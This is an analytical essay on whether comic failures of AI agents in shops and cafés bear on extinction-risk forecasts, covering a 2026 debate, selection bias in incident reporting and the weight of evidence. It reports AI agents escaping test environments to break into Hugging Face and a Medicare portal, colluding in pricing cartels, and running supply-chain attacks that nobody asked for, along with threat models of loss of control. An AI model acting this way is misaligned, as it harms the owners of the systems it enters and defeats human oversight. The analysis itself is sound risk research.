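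Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two members of the team, argue in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that the slowest part of research limits the speed of the whole. If agents did half of the work a hundred times faster and people did the other half at the old speed, research would go only about twice as fast. This argument offers reassurance about pace to people who fear that AI will improve itself faster than anyone can control it.

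Kapoor and Narayanan call their findings tentative, and the argument depends on how much of AI progress needs open-ended research. Agents already help with tasks that are easy to score, such as making AI systems run more efficiently. They doubt that this help would be enough for explosive progress, but they acknowledge that the weakness they found may not have to be overcome for AI to improve itself. Slower self-improvement would also not prevent misuse of existing systems.

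## The September 2026 dispute over human extinction

The fear that AI will improve itself faster than people can supervise it became front-page news in September 2026, when a researcher left Anthropic and warned that such a system could kill everyone. Many writers thought he was wrong and looked for arguments against his warning. By then there were plenty of embarrassing stories about Claudius, Luna and Mona, so the dispute is a good test of whether critics of catastrophe forecasts rely on such stories.

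### Coxon's warning and Hubinger's estimate

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training a language model. On 8 September he announced on X that he had resigned. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports his claim that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.

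Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct about what people there believed. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, backed Coxon, according to LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, according to Hindustan Times' *AI 'doomsday' debate*.

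The warnings lost some of their qualifications as they spread. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) applied Hubinger's figure to the period ending in 2030, although he had given it for a ten-year period. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* explains that he was worried about what the pressure to win would lead companies to do.

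Both men also said that current models could not cause extinction. Coxon told CNN that the worst these models could do was perhaps hack into something and damage infrastructure, so a failed café in 2026 does not contradict him. Using Mona's empty food counter against his warning also requires arguing that AI will not improve quickly, or that even a much better AI could not kill everyone.

### Imitation hackers and weak locks

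In July, OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Coxon called events like this "warning shots". A columnist on the Irish technology site TechCentral.ie described the same breach as "a simulation of thought copying hacker games" that met terrible IT security, and joked that the agents had not even managed to avoid cliché. The columnist's main argument is that language models have no mind, no memory and no model of the world, so they cannot decide to wipe out humanity.

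The columnist is right that poor security was part of the problem, but that isn't much comfort. A break-in is just as harmful if the burglar learned the technique from films. Weak security also gives a badly behaved system more access, which is one of the conditions for losing control of it. The claim that a language model has no memory is less relevant to agents, because developers give them notes and databases to compensate. The agents got in regardless of whether they have minds, which is a deeper question.

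The columnist does not find the breach reassuring either, and calls it extremely bad. The columnist also asks for regulation and accepts that a lab somewhere might possibly have an AI that threatens everyone.

In *Why the AI Merchants of Doom are Dead Wrong*, published on the climate change site Watts Up With That?, Worrall (2026) makes the simpler objection that hacking a weak computer system "does not equal global doomsday". That is true, and Coxon had said something similar about current models. But the weakness Worrall mentions is in the hacked system, so it is little evidence of how competent the attacker was.

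In *New York Times Latest Example of AI Doom Fear is Silly*, a post on the blog The Last Refuge, Sundance (2026) compares AI agents to the crawlers that search the web for whatever their operators specify. Sundance also writes that advanced AI can find ways around a password barrier. This argument relies on AI doing what its user asks, so it fits the July breach badly, because OpenAI had meant to keep its agents in an isolated environment.

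### How would AI kill everyone?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, answered Coxon on 10 September in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). He defends Coxon against personal attacks, believes that at least some companies sincerely hold these fears, and presumes that superintelligent machines will exist eventually. But he does not think that machines are trying to take over now or will be any time soon.

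Marcus mainly objects to the last step of the argument. Even if machines were superintelligent, wanted to take over the world and could not simply be unplugged, someone would still have to explain how they would kill every human being. Marcus has never seen anyone who fears this outcome explain it well. He thinks the best attempt is the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, but finds it unconvincing on this point. He also thinks such writers underestimate people and know very little about how wars work.

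Michael Vermeer studies the security risks of new technologies at the research organisation RAND. The Los Angeles Times article *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) describes how he and his colleagues examined three possible routes to extinction: nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). All three required human action, and anyone attempting them would have to overcome significant constraints, but the team could not rule out extinction. Vermeer calls forecasts of extinction "prophecies" because they all depend on untestable assumptions.

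Someone who fears superintelligence could reply that a beginner can expect to lose to a chess grandmaster without knowing which move will do it. This is a fair answer to the demand for a detailed plan, but it doesn't resolve Vermeer's complaint about untestable assumptions. Chess has fixed rules and a long record of grandmasters beating beginners, whereas nobody has observed a superintelligence fighting humanity.

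A disaster could also kill millions of people and still fall far short of extinction. Marcus makes this distinction himself. On 5 October he warned that AI would lead to loss of life and argued that letting companies regulate themselves was not enough (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*). His September headline did not mean that AI was safe.

Marcus uses AI's failures at work as evidence that AI won't take anyone's job any time soon, in an article summarised by Futurism's *AI Expert Says It's Time to Stop Freaking Out About AI*. One example is Klarna, a finance company that reversed its decision to automate customer service 11 months after declaring the workers obsolete. The reversal is relevant to whether companies can replace their staff, but it has little bearing on whether a future superintelligence could kill everyone. Marcus's main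 argument about extinction is different.

### Doubts about the numbers and the messengers

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told the Irish Times that predictions are guesses influenced by people's wishes. The article gives two estimates from her book. Nine expert forecasters put the chance of AI killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%. A study involving 89 superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) and other experts put the chance of extinction from AI by the end of this century at 0.38%. Véliz thinks the lower figure is probably closer to the truth, but concludes from the gap between them that everyone is "clueless".

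The estimates differ partly because the questions did, since killing most people by 2200 is a broader event than extinction by 2100. But Hubinger's estimate is more than 25 times the superforecasters' and covers a much shorter period, so they also disagree about the risk itself. Véliz's argument is a good reason not to treat Hubinger's 10% as a measurement, but it doesn't justify treating the risk as zero, because people who are clueless about a danger can't rule it out.

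An essay in Prospect criticises the media for deferring to people in the AI industry. Its author complains that journalists showed remarkably little interest in where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, and assumed that those who make the technology must know best. Emily Bender, a linguist, says in the essay that critics get ignored or put in a "sceptics box". The warning is useful because someone who knows how to train a model may know little about pathogens or war. But the insiders may still be right, and the essay's author also calls the risks of AI very real, from disinformation to the power of the companies.

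Other critics suspect that the industry is frightening people for money. The headline of Marx's *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* ends with the charge that the industry wants to fill its pockets. Wonkette (2026) mocks Coxon as a man who posted "crazy shit" after four months in a job. But Anthropic's employees must stay six months before their shares vest, so Coxon gave up his shares by leaving when he did. That makes a financial motive less plausible in his case, though it does not rule one out for the executives who stayed.

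The critics disagree about the effect of extinction warnings. Marcus thinks a decade of them has attracted investors and made the leading companies richer and more powerful. Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, also rejects the extinction claim, but suggests that it may help the movement against big tech.

### Unreliable agents and slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the strongest sceptical case that uses AI's unreliability. Both worked on the test in which agents wrote two rejected papers. Their original essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without being a separate species with its own plans.

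In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan argues that many bottlenecks lie between a more capable model and its effects on the world, good or bad. He expects those effects to take decades. He also rejects the label "AI sceptic", calls existential threats a valid worry and is glad that people are researching them.

Reliability is one such bottleneck. An agent may be capable of a task without being reliable, which means doing it properly nearly every time. *At a glance*, a list of Narayanan and Kapoor's essays, includes a February 2026 paper on measuring the gap between capability and reliability. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 20-step job without a mistake only about 36% of the time, assuming that its errors are independent and nobody corrects them. At 99.9% per step, the figure is 98%. A hospital might sensibly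 refuse the first agent and wait for the second, which gives people time to find faults and write rules.

Luna's forgotten attendance policy is reasonable evidence for this view. The argument doesn't require Luna to be stupid, or the mistake to be funny.

The "AI as normal technology" thesis is mainly about how slowly society absorbs a new technology, so no single model's success or failure would settle whether it is true. In a heading of *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their restatement of the thesis, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) tell readers who came round to it because GPT-5 disappointed them that they may not quite understand it.

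The weak point is that the company that trained an agent can use it internally straight away, even if a hospital takes years to adopt it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in OpenAI's own tests, so slow adoption elsewhere offered no protection. Some customers may also adopt agents before they are reliable.

Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this in their August 2026 essay on AI research, where they argue that the slowest parts of research will hold back self-improvement. They published the essay before Coxon resigned, so it does not respond to his claims. In 2024 they argued that estimates of existential risk were too unreliable to inform policy, an objection that would also apply to Hubinger's 10% estimate.

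Even someone who expects AI to become extremely capable very soon can dismiss extinction. Prakash Narayanan, a podcast host (not Arvind), expects AI to start improving itself within a year, but he told Shapira in *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050* that the chance of doom by 2050 was "literally zero". He argues that no single system can take over because many AI systems will compete and somebody has to pay for every data centre. Competition is a fair reason to doubt a takeover by one system, but it can't justify a probability of exactly zero. Competing agents can also cooperate, as they did on a tiny scale in the vending cartels.

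### Replies from people who fear catastrophe

Coxon's reply to people who cite today's clumsy agents is that he worries about their successors. He fears an intelligence explosion, in which AI helps build a better AI, which builds the next one even faster, until people can no longer supervise the process. He told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. Amodei gives some support to the first step, saying that AI's growing ability to help build its next generation has already sped up development.

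This reply is effective against a critic who relies only on present failures. But Coxon still needs good evidence for his timetable, and the two rejected research papers are modest evidence against the fastest version of it.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had answered a related reassurance almost a year earlier in *Import AI 431* (Clark, 2025). He compares humanity to a child who turns on the light to check a frightening shape in the bedroom. This time the shape is a real creature, he writes, but many people want to believe it is only a pile of clothes. He adds that some are spending "tremendous amounts of money" to convince the public that AI is just a tool. Critics make a similar accusation against his own industry. Both sides may have financial motives, but those motives do not determine what AI systems will be able to do.

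The fear also extends beyond AI companies' employees. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. He told the BBC's Newsnight that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", and Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* gives Hinton's own estimate as 10–20%. Soares, who runs a research institute devoted to the problem, wrote the essay opposing Marx's. Their involvement makes it hard to explain the whole warning as a sales pitch, though neither can show that a particular percentage is right.

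### Who uses comic failures against catastrophe

The clearest example of someone taking comfort from a bot's comic failure is a newspaper column from before Coxon's resignation. The Citizen's *Humans can beat the rise of AI slop* describes how Kitboga, a YouTuber who torments scammers, confused a criminal voice bot until it repeated "Albuquerque, New Mexico" endlessly. The columnist laughed and concluded that humans beat these bots by being illogical. He was answering people who say that AI is taking over, not a forecast of extinction. Even he did not think AI was harmless, since the column also suggests that AI targeting may have contributed to a deadly missile strike on a school.

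Arranged by how much they rely on AI being incompetent, the main arguments look like this:

| Source of the argument | Main reason for doubt | Reliance on incompetence |
|---|---|---|
| The Citizen | People can confuse bots | Heavy, with a comic example |
| TechCentral.ie | Language models have no mind | Heavy, with jokes |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Society adopts technology slowly | Moderate, through unreliability |
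| Marcus | Nobody has explained how everyone would die | Slight |
| Vermeer | The forecasts depend on untestable assumptions | None |
| Prakash Narayanan | Competing systems hold each other back | None |

The better-known critics in this dispute did not base their arguments on failed shops or stalled agents. Comic failures seem to appear as reassurance about AI taking over mostly in headlines, newsletters and minor outlets. Lowry's essay on recommendation software and Cooper's joke about the vending machine are examples. This finding is tentative because it comes from a small number of texts. Marcus alone has written a great deal about AI's mistakes, and a prominent critic may well have cited Claudius elsewhere as evidence against catastrophe.

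President Trump, the most powerful person to dismiss the danger, didn't cite any AI agent. In a post that Wonkette quotes, he called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a "HOAX" and listed it with his impeachments.

Some critics who think AI is incompetent see that as a reason to worry. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic argues that people need not wait for a future catastrophe to see AI doing damage. According to a caption with the article, exaggerated claims about AI have encouraged its use in war and health care before it is ready. If that is right, the kind of unreliability that is funny in an AI agent running a shop could kill a patient when AI is used in health care.

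## Whether comic and alarming incidents are selected alike

Coxon used the break-in at Hugging Face to support his warning, and Cooper used a vending machine for his joke. Both chose from incidents that other people had already filtered. An incident appears in an argument after someone chooses to run the test in which it happens, the operator chooses to publish it, journalists report it, readers share it, and an advocate decides it is worth citing.

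*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar funnel for the public databases that record AI incidents. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and report it, and then the database has to pick up the report and accept it as relevant. The biases at these stages multiply. To use invented numbers, if alarming incidents had a 50% chance of passing each of five stages and comic failures had a 60% chance, about 3% of the alarming incidents and 8% of the comic failures would pass all five. A modest advantage at each stage would make comic failures about two and a half times as likely to become known.

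In practice the stages don't all favour the same kind of incident.

### The tests people choose to run

When an agent runs a snack fridge, the worst likely result is a small loss and a funny story. The low stakes of trials in shops and cafés therefore largely ensure that any failures are comic, regardless of what the same agents might do with access to something more valuable.

Selecting comic incidents filters the evidence again. In *Using Humor to “Sell” Good Life Choices*, a dissertation on humour in advertising, Schiro (2016) describes the benign-violation theory, which holds that people find something funny when it seems both wrong and acceptable. Her example is a video of cats knocking over toddlers, which would stop being funny if a child got hurt. If an agent in a hospital ordered the wrong drug as confidently as Mona ordered eggs for a café with no stove, and a patient died, nobody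 would retell it as a comic failure. A collection of comic failures will therefore look harmless however dangerous agents are, because people list the harmful failures elsewhere.

The choice of tests can also make agents look more dangerous than the ones people normally use, because developers test internal models without the safeguards that public versions have. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, one such model was the OpenAI agent that broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. A public version might have stopped, but the agent's task was to research medical spending, which doesn't sound like a test designed to provoke a break-in.

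Hardly anyone publicises a trial of routine work. An agent that matches invoices correctly for a month gives neither side an incident to cite, so both the comic and the alarming incidents come from the extremes of what agents do. Vending-Bench produced both kinds, first the comic report to the FBI and later the alarming cartels.

### What operators publish, and how soon

Anthropic and Andon Labs, which staged the shop and café trials, wanted an audience and mostly announced the mistakes themselves. A company whose agent has entered someone else's computers has to consider the victim, and possibly a regulator, before it publicizes the incident.

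Delay is one difference that anyone can measure from public dates:

| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's first office shop | 13 March to 17 April 2025 | Late June 2025 | Anthropic published a report |
| Mona's needless purchases | From mid-April 2026 | By 12 May 2026 | Andon Labs and a barista described them |
| Intrusions by Anthropic's models in tests | From April 2026 | 30 July 2026 | Anthropic disclosed them |
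| Intrusions by Google's Gemini in a test | May 2026 | By late September 2026 | Google confirmed them |
| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | 23 September 2026 | Australia's prime minister announced it |
| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July 2026 | 16 July 2026 | Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it |

Gemini got into the systems of three companies. The Insider's Russian news report *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare* counts Google as at least the fourth large developer to admit such a case in 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

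The Medicare case is the best documented, because the Australian government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of past runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, twelve weeks after the break-in and at least four weeks after learning of it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters that the delay was "way too long", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The agent had accessed non-public files, but Albanese said there was no evidence that it had reached anyone's personal Medicare details.

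According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI explained that it had wanted to finish investigating and give the agencies a detailed account. The company accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

Some of the delay was on the Australian side. Nobody at Services Australia noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived. Victims can also have their own reasons for keeping an intrusion quiet. Information Age quotes the agency's head of information security, who planned to ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything without the other's consent.

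Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days after it ended, which shows that a victim who notices an intrusion doesn't have to wait for the AI developer to disclose it. But OpenAI did not disclose until late July that its own agents were responsible. Services Australia seems not to have noticed its intruder, and a government taskforce is looking into why.

Companies can take as long to disclose comic failures as alarming ones. Anthropic published its report on the first shop about ten weeks after the trial ended, and OpenAI took about as long to email Australia. But Anthropic's employees had watched the shop fail, whereas OpenAI had to search old records to find out about the portal.

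Because of the delays, people can end up judging agents by their comic failures before they hear about intrusions that have already happened. On 10 July 2026, the day before the attack on Hugging Face began, a newspaper reader could have known about many comic failures, including Luna's candles and Mona's eggs. By then an agent had broken into the Medicare portal, and Anthropic's models had been getting into real organisations' systems since April, but the public had not heard about either.

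Six cases are too few for a reliable average. The figures also leave out intrusions that nobody has disclosed yet, which could have the longest delays.

Reporting rules do little to correct this. Mengesha and colleagues describe laws in the EU, California and, from 2027, New York that require some developers to report serious incidents to the authorities, but these laws don't require anyone to publish the reports. Stock market rules have gaps too. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose in filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It has to leave out private companies such as OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

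OpenAI may start disclosing incidents faster. In September an Australian official quoted press reports that the company would publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. On that timetable, the public would have heard about the Medicare break-in in August, though OpenAI would still have taken weeks to find it.

### What journalists and databases pick up

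*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) warns that the AI Incident Database is not a representative sample of AI harms, mainly because it relies on the media, which favour surprising or controversial events. Surprising events include both comic incidents, such as an AI shopkeeper promising to turn up in a blazer, and alarming ones, such as an agent inside a government portal.

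The databases lean towards alarming incidents. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, acknowledges that its method favours "acute, legally visible, and socially alarming events". Harms that build up slowly, such as a child's growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a single event to report.

Incident databases are less likely to include comic failures than alarming ones, because they define incidents by harm. The AI Incident Database, which held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues wrote, requires alleged harm or near harm, and a surplus of candles hardly qualifies. The OECD's monitor is broader. It held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm, and it has entries for both the newsroom vending machine and the Stockholm café. A researcher who counted only database entries would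 probably find mostly alarming incidents, partly because the databases exclude most of the comic ones.

A small group also strongly influences what the AI Incident Database contains. 123 named contributors sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, and most of them mainly submit articles they happen to come across.

News coverage can depend more on novelty than on damage. Services Australia rated the impact of the Medicare break-in as "low", and the portal held only aggregate statistics. But The Insider cites Reuters' assessment that the break-in might be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. It became international news and strengthened the Australian government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

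Comic stories reach the press differently, because the operator often writes them up in a form that journalists can use. Andon Labs posted its account of Luna's first dismissal on 14 August 2026, Inc. picked it up, and SFist covered it on 19 August. Barmann admitted that SFist was "playing into the hand" of Andon Labs, but thought the story might show what ordinary businesses will do.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, points out that people report more incidents when AI is getting a lot of attention, but that individual incidents may get less coverage as AI becomes routine. Comic failures will probably lose coverage first, since a tenth AI-run shop with too many candles is less newsworthy than a tenth hacked government website.

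### What people share

Studies of AI incidents usually lack data on what people chose not to pass on. Berger and Milkman (2011), in *What Makes Online Content Viral?*, avoided this problem by recording all 6,956 articles that appeared on the New York Times home page between 30 August and 30 November 2008. About 20% reached the newspaper's most-emailed list. Human raters scored a random sample of 2,566 articles for anger, anxiety, awe, sadness and other qualities. The analysis controlled for each article's length, its author's fame and the time it spent in prominent positions.

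An article that scored one standard deviation above average for anger was 34% more likely to make the list. The same difference in score made an article 30% more likely to make it for awe, 21% more likely for anxiety and 16% less likely for sadness. This suggests that alarming incidents should spread well. The raters did not score amusement, so the results don't show how well comic incidents spread.

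Berger and Milkman tested amusement in a small experiment. The 49 participants read about a sausage company's new spokesman, who was a farmer in one version and a rabbi in the other, funnier version. Those who read about the rabbi rated their willingness to share the story at 3.97 out of 7, compared with 2.92 for the farmer. In a similar experiment with 45 participants, a more infuriating version of a story about an airline damaging guitars raised the rating from 3.37 to 5.71.

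Anger increased people's willingness to share a story about twice as much as amusement did, but the two experiments used different stories, so they can't show that anger generally has the larger effect. In both, people were more willing to share because the story made them feel more energized, which funny and frightening stories about agents could both do. More recently, Cacciatore, Yeo and colleagues studied reactions to a scientist's jokes on Twitter and found that people who felt more mirth were more likely to comment.

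Humour may have a larger effect on what readers take away from a story. In *Not a Problem*, McGraw, Schiro and Fernbach (2015) compared humorous public service announcements with matched non-humorous ones. People who saw the humorous version judged the problem less important to solve. In their second study, with a non-profit that teaches young adults about sexual health, humorous announcements were worse at getting people to look for health information.

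Schiro's dissertation followed this up with four more studies, some about texting while driving. An attempt at humour made the message seem less serious even when people didn't find it funny. But people liked the funniest adverts more, which could make up for this.

Research on complaints is closer to the stories about failed agents. In six studies based on social media and online reviews, McGraw, Warren and Kan's *Humorous Complaining* (2015) found that being funny helps people who want to warn others, entertain them or make a good impression. PsyPost's *Humorous complaining* (2015) reports that funny complaints also get more attention. According to Schiro, however, they get less sympathy and redress because the humour makes the problem seem benign.

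If the same is true of AI, a comic failure may reach many readers and leave them less concerned about the fault behind it, such as Claudius's trust in forged documents. But the evidence comes from adverts and consumer complaints, so it can't show how much humour changes opinions about AI.

### What advocates cite

Coxon cited real intrusions, and the failed shops hardly came up in the dispute over his warning. Advocates therefore seem to pick alarming incidents more often than comic ones when the subject is extinction. Comic failures appear more often in articles about jobs and current competence.

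People who use an incident to make a point also tend to drop the facts that weaken it:

| Case | Often missing from reassuring versions | Often missing from alarming versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's office shop | The business later became profitable | People stocked the shelves and approved purchases |
| Newsroom vending machine | About 70 journalists had access, and many were trying to break it | The stakes were snacks and a small budget |
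| Vending-Bench cartels | The agents could now pursue a goal for a simulated year | The instructions were to "do whatever it takes" |
| Stockholm café | Mona obtained permits and hired staff | A barista found Mona a surprisingly good boss |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI had meant to keep its agents isolated | Poor security made the break-in easier |
| Medicare portal | The government heard about it twelve weeks later | There was no evidence of access to personal records |

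Even when the first writer includes such facts, they are easy to lose each time someone shortens the story.

### A study that would measure the difference

Nobody appears to have counted how many comic failures and how many alarming incidents get through each stage. The incident databases can't supply the figures, because they mostly start with events that have already reached the press. A proper count would have to start with a fixed list of trials, just as Berger and Milkman started with every article on the home page. It could work like this:

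1. Developers and testing firms register every agent trial they plan to run in a year, including routine office work, before they know the results.
2. Coders who have seen no news coverage read the records of each trial and rate the outcome for competence, harm, alarm and funniness. They need separate ratings because an outcome can be both funny and alarming, as when Gemini decided to dismantle its firewall to fight an imaginary adversary.
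3. The researchers note whether the operator published the outcome and how many days that took.
4. Over the following year, they count news articles, shares and citations in arguments about AI risk. They would need to search news archives directly, because Richards and colleagues found that the number of reports attached to an incident in the AI Incident Database is not a true measure of media attention.

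Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 400 trials produce 40 comic failures, 20 alarming incidents and 340 outcomes that are neither. Operators publish 30 of the comic failures, and the press covers 20 of those. They publish 10 of the alarming incidents, and the press covers 9. Selection looks almost equal, because 50% of the comic failures and 45% of the alarming incidents reach the news. But operators hold back half of the alarming incidents and only a quarter of the comic failures, and the press offsets most of that difference by covering a larger share of the alarming incidents it learns about. If the press covers only 5 of the other 340 outcomes, selection distorts the news most by leaving out ordinary results.

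The hardest part would be persuading companies to hand over records they would prefer not to publish. An outside evaluator could code the records under a confidentiality agreement and release only the totals. Companies might still avoid registering their riskiest trials, which would bring back selection at the first stage. One year may also produce too few alarming incidents for a reliable comparison. With 20 alarming incidents and 40 comic failures, a difference between rates of 45% and 50% could easily be due to chance.

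A cheaper pilot could use the AI Village, which already has a list of past goals and a regular audience. Raters could score what happened under every goal and compare the scores with the coverage. The pilot would reveal nothing about what companies keep private, but it could show whether Gemini's plea for help got more attention than the work the other agents finished.

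## What a failure of competence can show about danger

Someone who hears that an AI agent ruined a shop rarely knows how many other trials the reporter left out. That number can determine whether the story is evidence of anything.

### How far one story should move a belief

A likelihood ratio of 1 means an observation is equally probable whether the hypothesis is true or false, so it shouldn't change anyone's mind. The further the ratio is from 1, the stronger the evidence.

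Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent fails a shop task 30% of the time if agents are dangerous and 60% of the time if they are not, because dangerous agents would be more competent. The likelihood ratio of a failure is then 30% divided by 60%, or 0.5. A reader who starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that agents are dangerous has odds of 1 to 4. If the agent fails a trial picked at random, the reader should halve those odds to 1 to 8, a probability of about 11%, so the reassurance argument works to that extent.

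Now suppose a reporter searches through 50 trials and publishes one failure. The reader learns only that at least one of the 50 agents failed. Even if agents are dangerous, the chance that all 50 would succeed is about 1 in 56 million. A failure was almost certain under either hypothesis, so the ratio is almost exactly 1 and the reader's belief should stay at about 20%.

Filtering weakens alarming stories too. Suppose that an agent breaks into someone else's computer system in 2% of trials if agents are dangerous and in 1% if they are not, which gives a ratio of 2:

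| What the reader learns | Belief in danger, starting from 20% |
|---|---|
| A shop failure in one random trial | 11% |
| A shop failure that a reporter found among 50 trials | 20% |
| A break-in in one random trial | 33% |
| A break-in that a reporter found among 50 trials | 29% |
| A break-in that a reporter found among 1,000 trials | 20% |

A break-in found in a search of 50 trials keeps much of its value as evidence, because a reporter could easily search that many and find none. A search of 1,000 trials is almost certain to turn up a break-in, whether break-ins are relatively common or relatively rare. People run far more agents than that every day, so a single story of a comic failure or a break-in is very weak evidence of how common such events are.

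The reporter could make the same research much more useful by publishing the total. At these invented rates, dangerous agents would fail about 15 of 50 trials and harmless ones about 30, so a report of 17 failures would raise the reader's belief that the agents are dangerous above 99%.

### What a hand-picked example still proves

One well-documented break-in is an existence proof. It proves that an agent can break in, however many uneventful trials the reporter ignored. Leaving out those trials only hides how often break-ins happen.

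A comic failure proves only that agents sometimes fail, which nobody disputes. Arguing from it that AI is not dangerous requires the claim that agents cannot do something dangerous, and one failed attempt can't establish that. Similarly, a video of a toddler failing to climb over a stair gate does not prove that the gate is safe, though a video of the toddler succeeding would prove that it is unsafe.

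An existence proof is only as reliable as the record of the event, and it holds for the conditions in which the event happened. *Path to Astra* (2026) names GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tried a pre-release version in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software or suppliers they trust, in 29.2% of runs. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the scope of the task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs.

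These percentages are more informative than an anecdote because they include the runs in which no such attack succeeded. They don't show how often the public version would attack anyone, since that version has its safeguards on.

By the same month, Luna had used up about $38,000 of its shop's budget. Luna ran on different models, but anyone who judged AI's cyber capability in 2026 by the shop's accounts would have been badly wrong.

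### Why one failure sets no ceiling

A failed trial shows what one model did with one set of equipment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tests a model much more thoroughly before publishing a score. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff first try the model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a scaffold that suits it and fix failures unrelated to its skill. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set. Mona, by contrast, was tried in only one café, and the scaffolding was part of the experiment.

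The age of the model also makes a big difference. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run on improving an already fast entry. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 cut training time by about 1% and 1.5%. Someone who had tested only the older pair might have concluded that the task was beyond AI. The newer models' gains are still modest, since METR estimates that people achieve each 1% reduction for about $2,500.

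Skill is also uneven within a single job. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the company's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users. Success rates can vary just as much among tasks of similar length. Among tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

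An agent can also score badly because it declines to cheat, as happened in the vending simulations. Repeated failures by a current, well-equipped model that is clearly trying would be much better evidence of a limit on ability. The two rejected research papers are closer to this kind of evidence than any of the shops.

### The sceptic's best ground

The failures in the shops and cafés are most relevant to loss of control, because an escaped system would probably need to keep to a long plan and see through the tricks of people trying to stop it. Luna lost track of its own attendance policy, and Claudius gave in to forged board papers. Hägele, Gema and colleagues point out in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) that the usual story of a superhuman AI pursuing the wrong goal assumes the AI stays coherent over a long period.

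METR's time horizons measure the first ability more systematically. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human completion time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is 80%. Both refer to how long the tasks take humans, not how long an agent can work alone.

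The gap between the 50% and 80% time horizons supports the sceptic's case. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that success half the time is a low bar and doesn't measure reliable performance.

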